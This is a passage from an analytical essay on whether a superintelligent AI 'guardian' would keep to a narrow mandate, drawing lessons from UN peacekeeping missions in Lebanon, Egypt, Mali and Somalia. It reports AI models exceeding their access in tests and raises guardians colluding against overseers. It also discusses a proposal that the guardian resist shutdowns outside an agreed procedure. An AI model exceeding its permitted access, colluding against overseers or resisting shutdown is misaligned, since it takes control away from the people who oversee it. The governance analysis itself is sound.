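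Amodei accused Axios of confusing an AI governing society with an AI completing a particular task. He opposes the first. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) explains that Amodei has mixed views on the second. He thinks letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish could save many lives, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses.

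This distinction explains what is wrong with the comparison to cars. A car's passengers choose where to go, and everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. Intercepting an engineered virus is similar, so a good record is a strong reason to let the guardian continue. Imposing a quarantine or drawing a border is different, because people disagree about what a better result would be. Ten years of stopping viruses would be very weak evidence that the guardian should do either.

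The line is harder to draw when somebody describes the task as an outcome. "Prevent pandemics from start to finish", for example, could include closing a country's schools. A pandemic could fall under either of two remarks by Amodei. He said in February 2026 that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and he has also said that people should keep many decisions even if they make them less well.

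The argument suggests that people would propose a larger role for a successful guardian without the guardian having to ask. It was about what people should want, so it provides no evidence of how a superintelligent guardian would behave.

### Why a guardian might stay narrow

An AI would lack many of the motives that enlarged human missions. It need not have a career, a budget to defend or pride to hurt. An attack on its machines need not make it angry, and it would not have to look strong in front of other armies. When critics asked Goertzel why his AI Nanny would not become a dictator, he replied that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. He argued that a system built to pursue certain goals would not automatically swap them for selfish ones.

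Goertzel also responded to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power because these are useful for almost any goal. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to systems competing for survival with others about as strong as themselves, and a guardian would have no such rivals. This answers the worry only in part, because a guardian with no rivals or selfish goals could still stop more viruses if it had more sensors and laboratories. But its designers could limit its expansion by telling it to do its job with the means it has been given.

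A guardian might also keep to a narrow mandate better than the Security Council can, because the Council cannot bind its own later decisions. An AI could apply the same instructions for fifty years, and governments could inspect its training to check what those instructions were. If it had turned down every border dispute brought to it, governments would stop bringing them, and it would face less demand to expand its role.

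An AI guardian could also be more even-handed. Peacekeepers with too few troops have tended to guard foreigners, officials and aid workers first, whereas a guardian could apply the same test to a suspicious laboratory in any country. It could also forget what it didn't need to report. One commenter on Neyman's essay pointed out that a police officer who searches a house for a virus and finds evidence of tax evasion cannot unlearn it, but an AI inspector could report on the virus and then have its memory of everything else wiped. The commenter thought this could justify much broader searches than people would accept from human investigators.

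The most important difference may be that a guardian would never need to leave. Foreign forces could not guard Somalia's food convoys or patrol Libya's skies forever, so governments set out to disarm the gunmen and remove Gaddafi instead. A guardian that never tired could spend centuries stopping each virus as somebody made it without addressing the causes of terrorism, so it would have much less need to reform anybody's country. The drawback is that it would stay for a very long time, and ten quiet years have already shown how a long stay creates dependence.

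### Why it might grow anyway

In the imagined case, the guardian's role grew because the panel interpreted the word "engineered" broadly, two governments asked for a ruling, and finance ministries closed the agencies. The guardian itself never wanted anything. The states that could amend its mandate would also have their own priorities, and in Liu's study international organisations tended to follow the priorities of their main sponsor.

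Another reader told the commenter who proposed forgetful inspectors that people would be right to distrust a promise to search only for bioweapons. Even if the promise were true at first, the searches would set a precedent, and somebody would be tempted to use them for other things. The reader allowed that a transparent enough AI might reduce the problem. Wiping the inspector's memory prevents leaks, but it doesn't stop a government from asking that the inspector also report tax evasion.

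A guardian that reliably refuses work outside its mandate would refuse to settle a border dispute between two governments, but it would also refuse to help against a natural pandemic. Most designers would find that unacceptable and would add an exception for emergencies. A person or panel would then have to decide what counts as an emergency, and would become the weak point. It would be better to include natural pandemics in the mandate from the start, because the governments would have agreed to it calmly and in advance, but the designers would still have to anticipate other emergencies.

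Designers may also be unable to produce the single-minded system that the hopeful case assumes. Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify a Nanny's goals precisely, and called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He was thinking of AI with explicitly written goals, which he expected to arrive first. He thought the problem might be more serious for a system that copied the structure of the brain and whose designers only weakly understood how it worked. The leading models of 2026 are not copies of the brain, but they look more like this harder case because they are neural networks that learn their behaviour from training, and their developers only partly understand them.

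A training process can teach a system more than its designers intended. One commenter cited "emergent misalignment", a 2025 finding that language models trained to write insecure computer code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The commenter inferred that a night watchman would probably have values and goals beyond its job, so nobody could trust it to be politically neutral. The inference goes further than the experiments, which tested how bad behaviour spreads, not whether an AI trained for a narrow, useful job would seek a larger one. But even good extra values could cause trouble. A guardian that cared about people in general would want to stop the bird flu, and perhaps the war over the valley too, for the same good reasons that moved UN officials in Somalia.

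Current AI systems sometimes exceed their limits. In tests that Anthropic reported in November 2026, its recent models occasionally used access outside the limits it had set them, though less often than an earlier model had, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The improvement suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour. But using someone else's password to finish a programming task is very different from reinterpreting a treaty, and the tests cannot show whether a superintelligent guardian would stay within its mandate. Giving one real power to find out would be unsafe.

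A guardian that started to grow would not face the shortages that have stopped human missions. The UN had to stop disarming Somalia's factions by force partly because no government would send more troops, but a guardian that earned its own money, as Neyman suggests, might never have to ask for more resources. Having enough to do its job would be a real gain, since shortages have also done great harm, most of all in Rwanda. Sponsors also eventually cut back a mission that takes on too much, because it usually does the extra work badly. A guardian might do that work very well, and then its sponsors would see little reason to stop it.

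## Which limits have held, and could they bind an AI guardian?

Human missions have usually stopped growing because someone could refuse them something they needed, such as votes, bases or troops. A very powerful AI might need none of these, so a limit that has worked on peacekeepers might not work on an AI guardian.

### Time limits: the interim force in Lebanon

In March 1978 Israel invaded southern Lebanon to fight Palestinian militants. In *Resolution 426 (1978)*, the UN Security Council (1978) set up the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) for "an initial period of six months", after which it would continue only if the Council so decided. In September the UN Security Council (1978) renewed the force for another four months at Lebanon's request, and the Council kept renewing it for 47 years.

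In June 2025 Lebanon asked for another year of UNIFIL, and in July the Secretary-General supported the request. According to This Is Beirut's *Security Council Grants Final Extension of UNIFIL’s Mandate*, France, which drafted the resolution, had wanted a routine renewal, but the United States wanted the mission to end. The compromise was resolution 2790 of 28 August 2025, which extended the mandate "for a final time", required UNIFIL to cease operations on 31 December 2026, and gave it up to a year after that to withdraw (UN Security Council, *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate*, 2025).

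The vote was unanimous, but several delegates were unhappy. The United Nations (2025) reported that China's delegate blamed "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member" and Britain's regretted that nobody had first assessed the withdrawal's likely effects. The American delegate pointed out that the first "I" in UNIFIL stood for "interim". The mission was meant to be temporary, but its renewal dates mattered only once a permanent member was no longer willing to let it continue.

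War broke out between Israel and Hezbollah in March 2026. By 1 June it had killed 3,412 people in Lebanon, according to health ministry figures in the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026). Israeli troops still occupy much of the south. About 11,000 people remain in a few villages in the occupied area and depend on UNIFIL to escort convoys linking them to the rest of the country, according to ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026).

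On 3 December 2026, UNIFIL's mandate was still due to expire at the end of the month (NEWSru.co.il, *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан*, 2026). Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, told Sewell and Mroue (*Lebanon's prime minister says a proposal is underway*, 2026) that France was preparing a resolution to let UNIFIL keep clearing mines, escorting convoys and monitoring violations while it withdrew. American officials were reportedly "open to considering" this, but nobody had agreed on a replacement.

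Designers could easily give an AI guardian an end date, but a sunset clause only forces a vote on renewal, and people may get used to voting yes. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Governments that had closed their own biosecurity agencies during ten quiet years would find it even harder to let a guardian lapse. If they did let it lapse, anyone planning an attack would know the date in advance and could wait for it.

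### Consent: Egypt in 1967 and Mali in 2023

Withdrawal of consent has ended missions much faster than time limits have. The UN Emergency Force (UNEF) went to Egypt in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France invaded. Its troops later patrolled the Egyptian side of the border with Israel. Israel never allowed them on its side.

Egypt and the UN disagreed from the start about how long Egypt's consent would last. Egypt's ambassador said the force must leave if Egypt withdrew its consent. Secretary-General Hammarskjöld replied that Egypt could not withdraw it until the force had finished its tasks, and that the two sides should negotiate if they disagreed about whether the tasks were finished. His account is in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)*. But UN Peacekeeping's history of the mission records that he also assured Egypt that the force could not stay without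 its consent. The two sides settled on a "good faith" agreement that left the question open.

On 16 May 1967, as tension with Israel rose, an Egyptian general asked the UN to pull its troops back from the border. Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, answered that a formal request would mean withdrawing all of them. Egypt made one on 18 May, Thant agreed that evening, and UNEF stopped work the next day. In the UN's *Report by the Secretary-General*, he argued that the force, which was down to 3,378 people, had no right to stay and no means of doing so. Egyptian troops had already moved up to the border, and if he had delayed, the countries that had lent soldiers would have started to take them home.

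Peacekeepers were stationed at the mouth of the Strait of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea, from March 1957, and nobody interfered with shipping while they were there. Egypt closed the strait to Israeli ships within days of their withdrawal. Israel had said it would treat a closure as a cause for war. It attacked on 5 June 1967 and in six days captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

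Thant denied that the withdrawal was a primary cause of the crisis, which he blamed on the wider Arab-Israeli conflict. He was defending his own decision, though, and Egypt would have found it much harder to close the strait if UN troops had still been on the shore. But those troops could not have held off the Egyptian army. Some historians think President Nasser had wanted only a partial withdrawal. If so, Thant's insistence on a full withdrawal or none may have worsened the crisis.

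MINUSMA, the UN mission in Mali, had spent ten years trying to support a peace agreement and protect civilians. In June 2023 the military government told it to leave "without delay", and the Security Council ended its mandate two weeks later. The government complained, with some reason, that the mission had not stopped the violence. It also had a less respectable motive, because in May UN investigators had reported that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in 2022. As the peacekeepers left, the army and northern rebels fought over the areas around their bases, and in November the army and Russian mercenaries took the rebel stronghold of Kidal.

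Consent is therefore the most reliable of these limits, but it is given or withdrawn by governments, which may be the main danger to their own people. A guardian that left whenever a government asked could not stop that government from committing genocide, because the government would ask it to leave beforehand.

Neyman's proposal is closer to Hammarskjöld's position. The major powers would consent once, by treaty, and no single government could withdraw afterwards. A superintelligent guardian could hold every government to the treaty, whereas Hammarskjöld had no means of holding Egypt to its consent. Hammarskjöld also assumed that the peacekeepers would one day finish their job, but a guardian would have to keep preventing catastrophes indefinitely.

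Consent might still limit a guardian's extra duties. A government could refuse the guardian's help with quarantines or vaccine factories without being able to stop it from intercepting an engineered virus. Thant refused to offer this kind of partial withdrawal.

### Money and troops

The UN has no army, so a mission can do only what the soldiers and money it gets from governments allow. UNEF shrank from about 6,000 troops to little more than half that, partly because the border was quiet and partly because the UN was short of money. In October 2025 UN officials said they would send home about a quarter of all peacekeepers because governments, above all the United States, had not paid enough.

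The options in the United Nations letter of June 2026 show how closely a force's tasks depend on its size. A successor to UNIFIL with about 5,525 personnel could watch roughly two-thirds of the line between Israel and Lebanon from fixed positions and put itself between the two armies. The smallest option, with 1,980 personnel, could observe and report but could not stand between the armies, and 1,250 of its personnel would be armed troops protecting 215 unarmed observers.

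A low ceiling thus limits what a mission can do, whatever its mandate authorizes. But it limits the mission's original job as well as any added tasks, and in Rwanda it hurt the original job most.

A guardian that improved itself and earned its own money would escape this limit. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the powers might supply its forces at first, and that it might have to rely on diplomacy if they would not give it enough. That would be a real limit, but the guardian could not then stop a determined invader.

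The powers could instead limit the guardian's computing power, but a fixed limit would not work for long. Suppose the guardian starts with ten times the computing power of its strongest rival, and the rival's triples every year. After two years the guardian has 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 times as much, and in the third year it falls behind. A relative limit, such as twice the strongest rival's computing power, would avoid this. It would need outside inspectors, though, because the guardian would also decide how powerful its rivals could become.

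The powers could more easily restrict equipment and data that the guardian would need only for work outside its mandate. A system that looks for engineered viruses has no obvious need for tanks or tax records. Such restrictions would make any expansion of the guardian's role slower and easier to notice, though they would not stop a superintelligence that was determined to get what it had been denied.

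### Outside review

The Security Council can overrule any UN peacekeeping mission, but the people living under one usually have nowhere to complain. In 2010 peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to hear claims, but the UN never set one up, and American courts ruled that it was immune from lawsuits. Courts have been more successful in holding governments liable. In 2019 the Dutch supreme court held the Netherlands partly liable for about 350 of the deaths at Srebrenica.

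Reviewers may also fail to use the powers they have. In 1967 an advisory committee of governments had the right to ask for a meeting of the General Assembly before UNEF left. Thant consulted the committee on 18 May, but it did not ask for a meeting, and he sent his reply to Egypt that evening. A meeting might not have changed anything.

For an AI guardian, the equivalent would be an independent panel that interprets its mandate. The panel would need its own scientists and sources of information so that it didn't have to rely on the guardian's account of the facts. It would also need the authority to order the guardian to stop.

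But an independent panel could enlarge the mandate too, as the panel did in the bird flu example by stretching the word "engineered". One solution is to let the panel rule only that something is outside the mandate. If the wording left real doubt, the guardian would have to wait for the governments that can amend the treaty. This rule would have blocked the reading that gave Bosnia's High Representative the power to make laws. It would also make the guardian slower to respond to a real threat that fell just outside the wording, so the governments would need some way to act quickly.

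Neyman also suggests dividing the guardian. One system would decide what to do, a second would check that the action was within the mandate, and a third would carry it out. The second system could work much faster than a human panel, but it would be a weak check if all its information came from the first.

### Dividing the work

A mission can more easily refuse a job that belongs to somebody else. The Australian-led force in East Timor kept to a narrow role partly because a UN government was due to follow. In Lebanon, the government was responsible for disarming Hezbollah. UNIFIL was supposed to help the Lebanese army keep unauthorised weapons out of the south, but its commander, Diodato Abagnara, told ABC News, "My mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah."

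That division of duties held, but the Lebanese government did not do its part and disarm Hezbollah. Israel's delegate cited Hezbollah's arsenal as proof that UNIFIL had failed. So a mission can keep to a narrow job and still lose its sponsors because nobody did the job it left to others.

Separate bodies may also depend on each other. The UN's unarmed observers in southern Lebanon belong to a different mission, created in 1948, but rely on UNIFIL for protection and supplies. UNIFIL's departure means the UN has to find them new guards.

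Applied to AI, this would mean one system for biological threats, another for dangerous AI, and perhaps a third to help governments avoid war. The powers could retire one without losing the rest, and a system built to examine viruses would be of little use in settling a border dispute. But some threats, such as a rogue AI that designs a virus, would fall under more than one system. The system that polices AI would also have to be stronger than any AI it might need to stop, including the other guardians, so it could end up in charge of them.

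Guardians of similar strength could watch one another instead. If Washington and Beijing could not agree on one system, Neyman suggests that a Chinese guardian might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. Neither country would then have to rely on its rival's system for protection against that rival. But Neyman does not settle what happens if the American guardian tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tries to stop the American guardian. They could block each other, which would leave Taiwan unprotected, or start a war between the two most powerful systems in the world.

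Three guardians could settle disagreements by majority vote. How much safety this adds depends on whether they are likely to fail together. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance a year of going badly wrong, and that it takes two to cause a disaster. If their failures are independent, the annual risk is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If half of each guardian's risk comes from a flaw that all three share, the annual risk is about 0.5 per cent, about seventeen times higher. That is still about half the risk of relying on one guardian. Shared flaws seem likely, because AI companies use similar training methods and much of the same data. Guardians might also learn to cooperate against their overseers, or one might attack another because of a false alarm.

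### Who has to agree?

All these limits face the same difficulty. A guardian that is easy to stop can be stopped by somebody who wants to start a war, but one that nobody can stop may be permanent, along with any mistakes in its design. UNEF was close to the first extreme, since one government removed it in a day. One reader of Neyman's essay tentatively favoured the second, as depicted in a novel the reader recommended, where a similar guardian runs the universe forever.

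Much depends on what happens when the major powers disagree. If the guardian needs their unanimous agreement to continue, any one of them can end everyone's protection, as the United States did with UNIFIL. Neyman instead proposes requiring unanimity to retire the guardian, which would let any one of them keep it running, as Russia or China can with the UN mission in Kosovo.

Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose five major powers vote independently once a year. While the world is dangerous, each has a 2 per cent chance in any year of wanting the guardian gone. Once the danger has passed, that chance rises to 80 per cent.

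| Rule | Chance it survives 20 dangerous years | Chance one vote ends it once the danger has passed |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to renew it | 13% | Over 99.9% |
| All five must agree to retire it | Almost 100% | 33% |
| Three of the five decide | 99.8% | 94% |

The 13 per cent is 0.98 to the power of 100, because all five powers have to say yes twenty times. Majority voting does well in both situations, but the figures overstate how well it would work, because allies vote together and their decisions are not independent. Major powers might also refuse to sign a treaty that let others outvote them, which is why the permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes. And three powers that wanted to attack the other two could vote to retire the guardian first.

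A notice period would help with that last problem. If retirement took two years, the threatened countries could prepare, and the powers could change their minds. The Council gave 16 months' notice of the end of UNIFIL's operations. Algeria's delegate asked the Council to be ready to revisit the decision, and war broke out during those months. But reversing the decision required another resolution, which the United States could veto. *France pushes to keep UNIFIL in Lebanon as US rejects extension* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the United States was still rejecting an extension in September 2026. A notice period is more useful if the majority that voted for retirement can also cancel it.

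Protection can also end in stages. Resolution 2790 allows UNIFIL to keep rescuing aid workers and helping to protect civilians, within its means, while it withdraws. If a vote to renew an AI guardian's mandate failed, the guardian could lose its extra duties first and keep intercepting engineered viruses for a few more years while governments rebuilt their own defences.

All these rules depend on the guardian obeying the vote. Unlike a UN mission, a guardian stronger than every government would leave only if its designers had succeeded in building it to do so. Neyman wants it to resist any shutdown that does not follow the agreed procedure, so somebody has to decide whether a vote was valid. If soldiers overthrew one of the five governments and voted in its name, someone other than the guardian, preferably the independent panel, should decide whether that vote counted. The powers could also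 keep physical control of the guardian's power supply, but then an enemy could try to seize it.

### Allowing slow expansion

A permanent ban on expanding the guardian's mandate would be simple, and the guardian could point to it whenever somebody asked for more, but it would also block responses to catastrophes the designers had not foreseen. If a new kind of weapon appeared in thirty years, the guardian would have to stand by even if it could stop the weapon.

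A ban on amending the mandate also might not stop it from expanding. People who cannot amend a mandate have a strong reason to reinterpret it, and a strained reading is harder to notice and reverse than an amendment. Or the powers could build a second guardian to do the extra work.

The alternative is to allow expansion through a slow, public procedure. Somebody other than the guardian would first assess the proposal. Britain's delegate said such an assessment was missing when the Council decided to end UNIFIL. Governments would then vote twice, at least a year apart. Sweden changes its constitution in a similar way, with two votes in parliament and an election between them. Each new duty would have its own end date, and dropping a duty would take fewer votes than adding one.

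The obvious objection is that a procedure for expansion encourages people to use it. Each addition might look reasonable, and after ten successful years few governments would want to vote no. Delay does not solve this. In Somalia, the Council spent months planning the mission to rebuild the state and still approved it unanimously. But delay keeps governments from deciding in the panic of an emergency. Only a day after its peacekeepers were attacked, and before anyone had investigated, the Council ordered the arrest of those responsible.

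Some emergencies, such as a natural pandemic, cannot wait a year. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless parliament extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60 per cent. The major powers could temporarily give a guardian quarantine authority on similar terms, with three votes out of five required for the first month, four for the next three months, and all five after that. From then on, one objector could end the quarantine authority, but not the guardian's original mandate.
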